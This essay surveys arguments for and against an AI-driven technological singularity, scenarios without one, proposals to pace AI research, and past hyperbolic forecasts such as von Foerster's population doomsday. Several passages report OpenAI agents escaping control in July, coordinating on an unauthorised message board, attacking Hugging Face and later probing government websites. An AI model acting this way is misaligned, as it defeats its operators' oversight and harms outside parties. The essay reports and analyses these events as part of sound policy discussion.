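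Walsh's last argument comes from the mathematics of computation, which shows that some problems stay hard at any realistic speed. If a program must try every combination of yes-or-no choices, each added choice doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices. If the program must instead try every order in which to visit a set of cities, the same speedup raises a limit of 20 cities to 22. Other problems are undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case, however fast it runs.

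These results are theorems, so no experiment with AI could weaken them, but their bearing on the singularity is less certain. As Walsh himself says, they mostly concern the worst case, and AI generally uses shortcuts that work well enough, although theory limits some of those too. Nobody has shown that designing a better AI system is one of the intractable problems, and human engineers have improved such systems for decades without looking for the best possible design. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam applies similar reasoning to building minds. He argues that most real problems don't scale linearly, so a godlike intelligence almost certainly won't create itself in the blink of an eye. His argument might not rule out a runaway that takes several years.

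### Practice that cannot be hurried

Reed's argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) suits current AI better than Walsh's, because Reed accepts that machines may soon automate AI research. He denies that this would quickly lead to a machine that is superhuman in every field. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed thinks automated researchers sealed in a data centre would raise their models' test scores faster than the models' usefulness outside it.

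Reed begins by observing that AI systems become good at what they get to practise. By his account, Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models, says each environment takes an engineer a week and addresses a single observed failure. Reed takes this as a sign that general ability doesn't arrive all at once. AI improved faster at programming because programs are text, and the internet holds an enormous number of them. For most other work, it holds descriptions and advice rather than the work itself. A model trained on these is like a chess program that has studied the commentary but never seen a game. Anthropic's model Claude, for example, writes persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

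Reed considers three ways around the problem. First, better algorithms might learn from less data, but he answers that greater efficiency doesn't help where the relevant data don't exist. Second, automated researchers might simulate the practice. They would then have to judge success at tasks they don't yet understand, and such judgements are unreliable even in programming. He reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software. He adds a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that customers and voters reveal what they want by choosing, so some of the information doesn't exist until somebody offers them a choice. Third, the automated researchers might invent a method of learning on the job, so that the machine could learn everything else after leaving the data centre.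 Reed doubts that they could tell a good method from a bad one without a varied supply of real problems to test it on.

The board game is his weakest example. A computer can play Dominion against itself millions of times, as AlphaZero did with chess, so Claude's weakness at the game shows only that it hasn't had that practice. His argument is stronger for work whose results take months to appear. Running more copies of a model does little to shorten a drug trial, an election campaign or the wait for a new factory.

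Reed cites Patel as an ally for writing that an intelligence explosion would have to be broadly deployed, but Patel's reply to Wu, that narrow advances often spread, also counts against Reed. However, Patel's main evidence comes from mathematics, where answers can be checked without leaving the data centre, so it doesn't test Reed's claim. A fairer test would be to give a model trained almost entirely on code and mathematics a job it had never practised, such as editing video. If it soon did the job as well as a professional, Reed's claim would be hard to defend.

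Even if Reed is right, superintelligence remains possible, as he says himself. He doubts that the world will look remotely normal in fifty years. AI companies already have customers whose work their models can learn from, and he suggests that the companies could also build factories where workers wear cameras and motion sensors. Progress would then depend on how fast AI spread through the economy, which would be much slower than copying software.

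### The burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, claims less than the other critics and is harder to refute. He argues that a singularity requires such unusual growth that we should consider it improbable until someone produces strong evidence for it, and that nobody has done so. He does not claim that a singularity is physically impossible, and he grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level.

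For a singularity to occur, the growth of machine intelligence has to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks it isn't enough to show that such growth is possible or to offer a few considerations that suggest it. He lists reasons why growth usually slows, including that discoveries get harder to make and that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. He then asks whether the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom are strong enough to outweigh these reasons.

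Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis, that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, with the example of Turing. Turing's design ability differed rather little from an average person's, yet he helped to design the computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and can't show that the relation would last through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also switches from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was, yet much less able to design a computer. The example also fails if the thesis is only about design ability, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. Chalmers maintains that the thesis has to hold for only a hundred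 or so steps, but the Turing example covers one at most.

Bostrom's argument is more detailed and rests on a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Bostrom's argument for hyperbolic growth depends entirely on the assumption that a machine gets easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. The rate of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the machine, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose machines do all the design work, so that a machine of intelligence 2 supplies twice the effort of a machine of intelligence 1. If recalcitrance stays at 1, the first machine improves by 2 units a year and the second by 1. Each gains 100 per cent of its current intelligence a year, so growth is exponential. Bostrom instead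 assumes that recalcitrance falls to 1/2 at intelligence 2 and 1/4 at intelligence 4. Machines at those levels then improve by 4 and 16 units a year, or 200 and 400 per cent, so growth is hyperbolic.

He supports that assumption with Moore's Law. If people doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months with roughly constant effort, each unit of improvement must have taken less and less effort. But Thorstad cites an estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept up the pace only by adding more labour and capital. Capacity is also not the same as intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

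Bostrom also argues that a digital copy of a brain could be streamlined once it existed, that a machine could learn from the whole Library of Congress, and that hardware could get faster. Thorstad finds these claims plausible but doesn't think they show that improvement would continue long enough to produce a singularity. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, but Thorstad says this merely restates the hope that it will happen.

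Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that exponential increases in computing have brought at best linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. Walsh's remark about scales applies here, because chess ratings are already logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so when a rating rises steadily, the odds rise exponentially. Thorstad invited believers to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. They can now point to the length of the tasks AI completes, which by Clark's figures grew more than a thousandfold between 2022 and 2026, though it is debatable whether task length measures intelligence.

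The burden of proof depends on the claim. In the discussion under Harris's summary, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed calling it a singularity if the economy grew more than tenfold in a decade, or about 26 per cent a year. That would be astonishing, but claiming it requires much less evidence than claiming that something will reach infinity in 18 months. Jaime Sevilla pointed to economic models in which growth becomes hyperbolic even though ideas get harder to find. Thorstad replied that he had never called the increasing difficulty of finding ideas decisive. RobertM asked what evidence, short of the runaway itself, would satisfy Thorstad.

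That is a reasonable thing to ask, and METR's finding at Anthropic is part of an answer. It is direct evidence, which Chalmers and Bostrom did not have, that AI can speed up AI research. Yet Thorstad could object to it as he objected to the Turing example, because it comes from one company over a short period. Evidence from several generations of models would be harder to dismiss if each generation needed less human help than the last and brought at least as large an improvement, without a matching increase in chips.

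## What the future looks like if it never happens

If Thorstad is right, people should plan for a future without a singularity, but such futures differ widely. AI disappoints in some of them and surpasses every human expert in others. One ends in nuclear war, and another depends on governments choosing to hold AI back.

### The Age of Failed Dreams

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the notes for a talk to the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) tried to imagine a future in which his forecast had failed. He reasoned that nobody can usefully plan beyond a singularity, but that if none is coming, plans for more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal. He still regarded a singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. The Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), omits the word "non-catastrophic",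 which makes him sound more confident than he was, because he also thought many catastrophes were plausible.

Two years earlier, Vinge (2005) had warned a computing conference against relying on any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or on any single grand projection. He advised his audience to work out several credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each.

Vinge thought the main symptom of a missing singularity would be that people never learned to write software that could exploit faster hardware. Chips would keep improving, but the big projects meant to use them would fail so badly that customers walked away. Attempts at total automation would fail more spectacularly. Human air traffic controllers occasionally direct two aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point. As buyers lost interest in better chips, manufacturers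 would slow down, and Moore's Law would end even though physics allowed it to continue. Materials research would then stagnate, partly for lack of better computers. People would have superb audio-visual entertainment and enormous databases, but no software that could use the data properly. Vinge called the early years of this period the "Age of Failed Dreams", and imagined nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

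In the 2005 talk he had summed up the software problem in a mock law, "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the most a software system can achieve rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. If a thousandfold improvement in hardware adds one unit of usefulness, a millionfold improvement adds only two. Exponential improvement in hardware would then yield only linear progress.

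Most of these symptoms are absent in 2026. Vinge expected that writing software would remain a job for software engineers. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, an opinion column otherwise unimpressed by AI, accepts that AI can now fully automate basic coding and that people who know no programming language can make a simple app. Investors evidently think it can do more. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on 30 November after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that Claude had helped the company build its own replacements for outside software. Enormous databases haven't proved unusable either, since AI companies trained their models on enormous collections of text. Vinge may have overestimated the quality of the entertainment, as the Business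 Standard columnist complains that poor AI-generated material has flooded YouTube and Spotify.

Demand for chips has risen, but much of the money spent on them is borrowed. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*, another opinion column, cites a Federal Reserve report that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, five times the total for 2023. If the returns disappoint lenders, demand could still drop quickly and with little warning. Vinge expected stagnation in materials research to follow from the collapse in demand, so it would come later.

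Automation has failed spectacularly at least once, though not in the way Vinge described. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the July escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. Vinge was thinking of billion-dollar systems that didn't run, whereas OpenAI's system ran well but its operators lost control of it. The slow spread of self-driving cars is closer to what he had in mind.

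Murphy's counterpoint has also held up better than the rest of the scenario. In his November essay on Noahpinion, Smith reports a finding by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, as it would under a logarithmic law. So far, though, companies have been willing to pay more, and progress has continued.

If the Age of Failed Dreams began in the next five years, models trained on much larger clusters of chips would be hardly better than their predecessors. Companies would cancel chip orders even though engineers still knew how to make faster chips. If instead the new data centres fill up and each generation of models does work the last one couldn't, Vinge's explanation for why the singularity doesn't happen will have been ruled out by 2031, though it might still not happen for some other reason.

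### Three paths over thousands of years

Vinge then asked what would become of humanity over the next 50,000 years. He plotted population against the power of the largest machine people could build, from 0.3 kilowatts in prehistory to 13 gigawatts for the biggest modern power stations. He then drew three ways the line might continue.

In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear confrontation and mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side will attack because both would perish. The doctrine fails one "bad afternoon", the survivors fall back to the Stone Age, and humanity dwindles to extinction. Vinge thought people were rightly terrified of nuclear terrorism but had forgotten the danger of the years from 1970 to 1990, when tens of thousands of warheads could have gone off within days.

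In "The Golden Age," Vinge's happy alternative, the population settles peacefully at around 3 billion, well under half of today's, and a high standard of living for everyone follows. With education, hope and good communications, ordinary people prove wiser than their elites. Vinge wanted research on extending life because people who stay young for centuries would have a personal stake in the distant future and remember the distant past.

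In "The Wheel of Time", disasters and recoveries alternate endlessly, and the heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost tools. Vinge considered this much more plausible than the Golden Age, though he admitted that we know almost nothing about such cycles except that the worst could kill everyone. He wanted self-sufficient settlements in space so that civilisation would not depend on a single planet, and he opposed any major programme of human spaceflight that didn't first aim to make launches at least ten times cheaper.

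These paths depend less on failed software than his talk suggests. Nations can drift back to nuclear confrontation whether AI succeeds or fails, and useful but limited AI wouldn't prevent a Golden Age. The paths also differ greatly in how soon anyone could recognise them. A return to MADness might be visible by 2031, with nuclear states enlarging their arsenals and again treating mutual destruction as the basis of their security. A Golden Age would show only faint signs by then, perhaps longer healthy lives and calmer relations between rivals. Five years of evidence can't confirm the Wheel of Time, since one disaster followed by a slow recovery is compatible with almost any long-run future.

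### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor describe a future in which AI works but the world still changes at a familiar pace. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

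Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that run at different speeds. Researchers can invent a new method quickly. Turning it into a product takes longer, because the product has to be reliable at a particular job. Adoption is slowest, because people have to change their habits, organisations and sometimes laws. Suppose a new model reads medical scans better than any radiologist. A hospital still has to connect it to its records, satisfy regulators, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain its staff, and the model's accuracy doesn't speed up any of these steps. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore maintain that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", a passage quoted in TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders*.

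In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that the transformation would take decades because there were so many bottlenecks between capability and impact. Mounk sympathised, recalling that in 2017 someone now very famous in Silicon Valley had pointed to a green field and said that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. But he objected that a technology on the scale of electricity still sounds fairly abnormal. That is a fair complaint about the word "normal", which has caused confusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) insist that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They add that people who came round to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. Their thesis is about adoption, so the quality of any one model is little evidence for or against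 it.

Smith argues on Noahpinion that technologies usually spread through an industry once they cross a threshold of usefulness, causing a rapid, brief burst of productivity there. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machinery, and calls such bursts "little local Singularities". Slow change across a whole economy may thus consist of many quick upheavals at different times. This fits what Narayanan and Kapoor expect for the economy as a whole, but it is less reassuring for people working in an industry during its upheaval.

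The normal-technology view is weakest when applied to AI laboratories. A company's researchers can start using its new model the day it is ready, without waiting for a regulator or a retraining programme. METR found a nearly twofold speed-up from AI at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Slow adoption elsewhere does little to restrain how laboratories use AI in their own research.

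In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct unless some discontinuity intervenes, and he named recursive self-improvement as one that might. He doesn't think it has arrived. The essays listed in *At a glance*, on Narayanan and Kapoor's site, include one from August on two case studies, whose title is the claim that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. But because the framework assumes no such discontinuity, it describes a world without a singularity and gives little reason to expect that world. Narayanan makes a bolder claim in the keynote, that even if companies achieve recursive self-improvement, no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. How well that holds depends on the kind of bottleneck. AI can take over some of the work of adoption, such as connecting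 software and preparing documents for regulators, but it can't hurry a drug trial or an election.

If he is right, the models of 2031 will be far better than today's, yet most present occupations will still exist, with different daily tasks. Only 14 per cent of workers used generative AI daily in a PwC survey cited by the Business Standard columnist, and that share should rise gradually each year instead of jumping after each release. If an occupation employing millions of people largely disappeared within a year or two of one model's arrival, that would be strong evidence against his view.

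### Fast progress without a runaway

AI might also keep improving at its current pace for many years without the improvement feeding on itself strongly enough to run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam expects something like this. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, but still expects progress to be incredibly rapid compared with nearly any other technology.

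Smith thinks people make too much of the difference between an intelligence explosion and steady progress. In the preface to Naam's essay, he writes that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not an explosion happens in 2027. In November, he argues that at the present steady rate machines will become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, and that even robotics looks solvable with current methods. It isn't obvious to him that an explosion would be more dangerous than this, or that people could tell the two apart. Since he doubts that anyone could halt AI, he sees little use in arguing about whether an explosion is coming.

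He is probably right about the outcome. Someone deciding what a child should study, or whether to build an industry on routine desk work, may reach the same decision whether machines outdo experts in 2029 or in 2039. But a society also has to correct mistakes along the way, and its ability to do that depends heavily on the speed of the change.

The reason, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is that a sudden AI takeoff would give little warning, so people would have to prepare every safeguard in advance, with no chance to learn by trial and error. A slow takeoff would give many people many chances to influence the outcome, but no one would be in charge, and competition between companies and governments would decide much of what happens. In his 2005 talk, Vinge similarly called a transition lasting hours or days "tailor made for nightmares",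 but thought one lasting years might leave time to plan and to build good relations with the new minds. The Long Now Foundation records that he answered "About four hours" when his host asked, after the 2007 talk, how long AIs would be clever enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to want to keep it.

The attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of how long it takes to correct a failure. OpenAI's agents got loose in July, and Amodei published an outline of a law to prevent such failures at the end of November, more than four months later. Congress has not yet passed such a law. At the ordinary rate of progress, a safeguard designed for July's models would have to work on models about four months more advanced. If automated research produces more than six years of progress in one year, as Patel expects, the gap would be more than two years of ordinary progress, and the next failure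 would probably look quite different.

Smith's own essay supports this answer. He concedes that slowing AI down so that safety research can catch up might work if progress is steady, but says the research would immediately fall behind in an explosion. Since the policy could work in one future and would fail in the other, it is useful to know which is coming. Given the uncertainty, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it fails should superintelligence arrive in 2027, and also bad if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later.

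If AI progress stayed fast over the next five years without a runaway, models would keep setting records at a fairly constant pace. Machines would do a growing share of AI research, but each year's improvement would be about as large as the last and probably cost more. By 2031, AI might outperform the best specialists at most work done on a computer. Forecasters would still be able to say roughly what the following year's models would do, so by Vinge's definition there would have been no singularity. This future would start to look unlikely if the yearly gains kept growing while spending grew no faster than before.

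### Slowing down on purpose

The remaining way to avoid a singularity is to decide against one. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research, since no company or country is in a position to slow down alone, but they didn't ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories, who include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, don't all want research to be slowed. Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he would prefer a planned response to a panicked one, though he considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful.

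Then companies began to slow their work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, after its agents probed US government websites. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow improvements in capability and promised that progress would still seem fast. He had opposed similar proposals in 2023, when he thought models were too weak to do much harm. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him.

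Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts that President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. American law is another obstacle. Holland & Knight warn that courts may treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as an illegal restriction of output under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* offers one encouraging precedent. At Asilomar in 1975, biologists did much to keep research on new DNA techniques from outrunning their understanding of its risks. But commercial rivals rarely hold back as those scientific rivals did.

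By December the results were modest. Amodei (2026) still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and safety standards that rise with capability. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and The Straits Times reports that the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*,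 but they insisted that companies must keep building smarter AI.

Solomonoff's infinitely many doublings fit into a few years only because each takes half as long as the one before. If every generation must also wait a fixed number of days, they no longer fit. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. If each generation doubled some measure of capability, that measure could grow at most about 67-million-fold, 64-fold and 16-fold a year, respectively. Even the 14-day wait rules out a mathematical singularity, but 67-million-fold growth in a year would still count as a technological singularity.

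Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He compares AI companies to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow to 85 when he ought to stop the car. If six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, as Häggström supposes, Anthropic's own rule would add only 84 days in total, far short of the year or two that Amodei asked for in September. The proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to what Amodei asked for and makes the law a serious proposal by his standard.

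Outsiders also can't check the voluntary measures. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the wait. Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn. The post still argues that Anthropic delayed something, because its share prospectus mentioned a delay in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

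Most advocates of slowing down want superintelligence to come later and more safely, so success on their terms would only postpone a singularity. Amodei's speed limit is meant to be more lasting, since it would restrain the runaway itself while allowing AI to improve. By 2031 it should be fairly clear whether such a limit can hold. If it does, waiting periods would be law in the United States, China would observe something similar, and inspectors would know what was running in the largest data centres. An official would also have blocked a training run that a company wanted to start. The hardest test will come when a company waiting out its 60 days learns that a competitor has overtaken it.

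## What became of earlier trends that pointed to infinity

In 1960, three researchers in the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department calculated that the human population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They thought the runaway was already under way and asked for a limit on population growth, much as Amodei wants a speed limit to stop a runaway that may never come. Few forecasts of a singularity have named the day as this one did, and the population fell below its projection in the 1990s.

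### The population that was due to reach infinity

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) suggested in *Doomsday* that the growth rate of a human population should rise with its size. Most biologists assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and attract predators. The population then follows an S-curve, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. The paper suggested that crowding has the opposite effect on people, because they can communicate and form coalitions against nature, and a larger coalition copes better than a small one.

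If the growth rate is simply proportional to the population, growth is hyperbolic. To find the exact curve, the three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula, in which t is the calendar year:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost a pure hyperbola. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent.

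The point 0.87 of the way through 2026 falls on 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an alumni article, calls the formula tongue-in-cheek and says he had performed magic in his youth. The fit had an uncertainty of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. The curve itself is still worth testing against the World Bank's population figures in FRED's *Population, Total for World*. In the table, the formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until that date, and the actual rate is the growth over the following year.

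| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Growth rate in the formula | Real growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 0.8% |

For more than thirty years, the formula's only error was to underestimate the world's population. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. After that, the population quickly fell behind. For 2025 the formula gives 96 billion people, while the World Bank counts 8.2 billion.

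The slowdown appeared in the growth rates before it appeared in the totals. Real growth fell below the formula's rate in about 1975, but by then the population was so far above the formula's figure that the formula took nearly twenty years to overtake it. Anyone who compared only the totals in 1990 would have concluded that the population was still keeping up with the hyperbola.

World population stopped following the curve because people began to have fewer children. Population growth peaked at 2.3 per cent in 1963, three years after the paper came out, according to Our World in Data's *Population Growth*. Women had an average of 4.7 children in 1960 and 5.3 in 1963, according to FRED's *Fertility Rate, Total for the World*, and the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the number at 2.25 today. Famine and disease had little to do with the slowdown, since life expectancy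 kept rising. People became better at coping with nature, much as von Foerster and his colleagues had expected, but they stopped using their gains to raise larger families. The population doubled in 37 years between 1950 and 1987, the fastest doubling on record according to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023). The UN now expects it to peak at a little over 10 billion in the 2080s and then shrink.

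*Doomsday* proposed cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, so that the average family would have just over two children. The birth rate later fell roughly that far. One can therefore defend the paper as a warning, especially as its subtitle said the forecast would hold only if the population grew as it had for two thousand years. But nothing in the fitted curve indicated that this pattern of growth was about to end.

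Even if every couple had wanted a large family, the formula would have failed before the date it gave for an infinite population. For 2025 it requires the population to grow by 53 per cent in a year. Since about half of all people are female, women and girls of all ages would have had to average more than one birth each that year. The formula also fails for the distant past. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated from it that the first human being would have lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

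The fit was persuasive because it gave nearly the same date whenever one did the calculation. By the paper's calculations, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. A forecast that gets more precise as data accumulate looks like a law of nature, but this relation ended within one generation after holding for about a hundred.

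### From population to the economy

The economist Michael Kremer later gave a better explanation of the hyperbola in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993). He combined two assumptions, which Collins (2013) summarises in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*. The first is that more people have more ideas, and everyone benefits from each idea, since one farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop another from using it. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that better technology raises incomes only briefly, because the population grows until the gain is gone.

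Let P be the population and A the level of technology. On Malthus's assumption, P is proportional to A, so the two grow at the same rate. If every person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, the growth rate of A is proportional to P. The growth rate of P is then also proportional to P, which gives von Foerster's curve.

Kremer tested this against estimates of world population going back to one million BC, and found that over most of history the growth rate did rise with the number of people. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth, as one would expect if people are the source of ideas. This comparison is better evidence than the curve alone because it tests the mechanism. Kremer did not use the relation to predict a date for doomsday, and by 1993 it was clear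 that the relation no longer held.

It is harder to say how well the trend held before then. The economist Brad DeLong (1998) lists the population figures that Kremer used. They imply that population grew by about 0.04 per cent a year in the first millennium AD, 0.09 per cent from 1000 to 1500, 0.2 per cent from 1500 to 1750 and 0.5 per cent in the century after that. These rates rise with population, as they would if the trend held. But the same figures imply growth of 0.12 per cent a year in the last millennium BC, nearly three times the rate of the following thousand years, when there were more people.

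The ancient figures are also partly guesswork. The U.S. Census Bureau has collected the main estimates, which range from 170 million to 400 million people for the year 1 and from 1 million to 10 million for 10,000 BC. Kremer relied on the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who put the population at 170 million in the year 1 and 265 million in the year 1000. Jean-Noël Biraben's estimates for the same years are 255 million and 254 million, which imply no net growth over the thousand years.

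Figures for the whole economy are weaker still, because nobody measured output in antiquity. DeLong's *Estimating World GDP* covers the period from one million BC to the present, and one of its methods infers ancient incomes from population growth. Between 1850 and 1950, populations grew faster where incomes were higher, as long as incomes were low, and DeLong assumed that the same relation held in earlier times. Long-run series for world output built this way therefore partly reflect population history and can't independently confirm it. In the copy of the paper hosted by Equitable Growth, DeLong warns that his estimates' agreement with other people's does not make them correct.

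The economist Robin Hanson (2000) used DeLong's preferred series, with newer population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC. He described history as a sequence of growth modes (hunting, farming and industry) rather than one accelerating curve. Within each mode the economy grows exponentially, and much faster than in the mode before. Growth speeds up suddenly between modes, but nothing becomes infinite at any date. The model allows for a fourth mode as much faster than industry as industry was than farming.

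The main objection to using Hanson's model as a forecast is that its three growth modes give only two transitions, too few to say much about when a third would come, particularly since one of them happened in prehistory and has an uncertain date. The model is still a useful check on the hyperbola, because a series of exponentials, each faster than the last, and a smoothly accelerating curve can both pass close to the same few points. If the series of exponentials is right, we should expect the steady growth of recent times to continue until something starts a new mode.

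David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to fit the whole record. Earlier curves left out chance, but Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built it into the model. Growth tends to change as the economy gets larger, while random shocks push it up or down, so from any starting point the model gives a range of possible futures instead of a single line. Roodman fitted it to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC or earlier and ran it forward from 2019. Nearly all the paths reach infinity, half of them by 2047.

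In a revised version, Roodman (2026) keeps the same median year and reports that most past observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. This fit is almost too good, because only about a fifth of the observations should land in that band if the model has the right amount of randomness. Perhaps the world economy was less subject to chance than it is in the model. The ancient figures may also be smoother than ancient history was, because scholars filled the gaps between a few guesses.

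Roodman calls infinite output implausible and notes that the model fits the stable growth of recent decades poorly. If the model includes natural resources that the economy can use up, the infinities disappear, and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concludes that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, and that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

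He also wrote an essay on the work for general readers, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). A commenter on its forum edition objected that the explosion follows from the assumptions. If growth depends on innovation and innovation increases with population, simple algebra leads to infinity, and the advanced statistics only supply the year. The evidence from Kremer's isolated societies supports these assumptions. But the assumptions describe a world in which extra output produced extra people, so the 2047 date is only as credible as the belief that something like this still happens.

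### Charts on which the end is always near

Ray Kurzweil's argument in *The Singularity Is Near* relies less on population or output than on lists of milestones. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" covers major events across millions of years, plotting how long ago each one happened against the time until the next, on logarithmic axes. The points lie close to a straight line, which seems to show that the time between events is shrinking towards zero.

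In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly argues that the line proves little because it would show a singularity at whatever time somebody drew it. Kurzweil's points stopped about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum continued the line to his own day, it suggested that the singularity was happening then. Kelly says a chart drawn in 1800 would likewise have shown a singularity in 1800.

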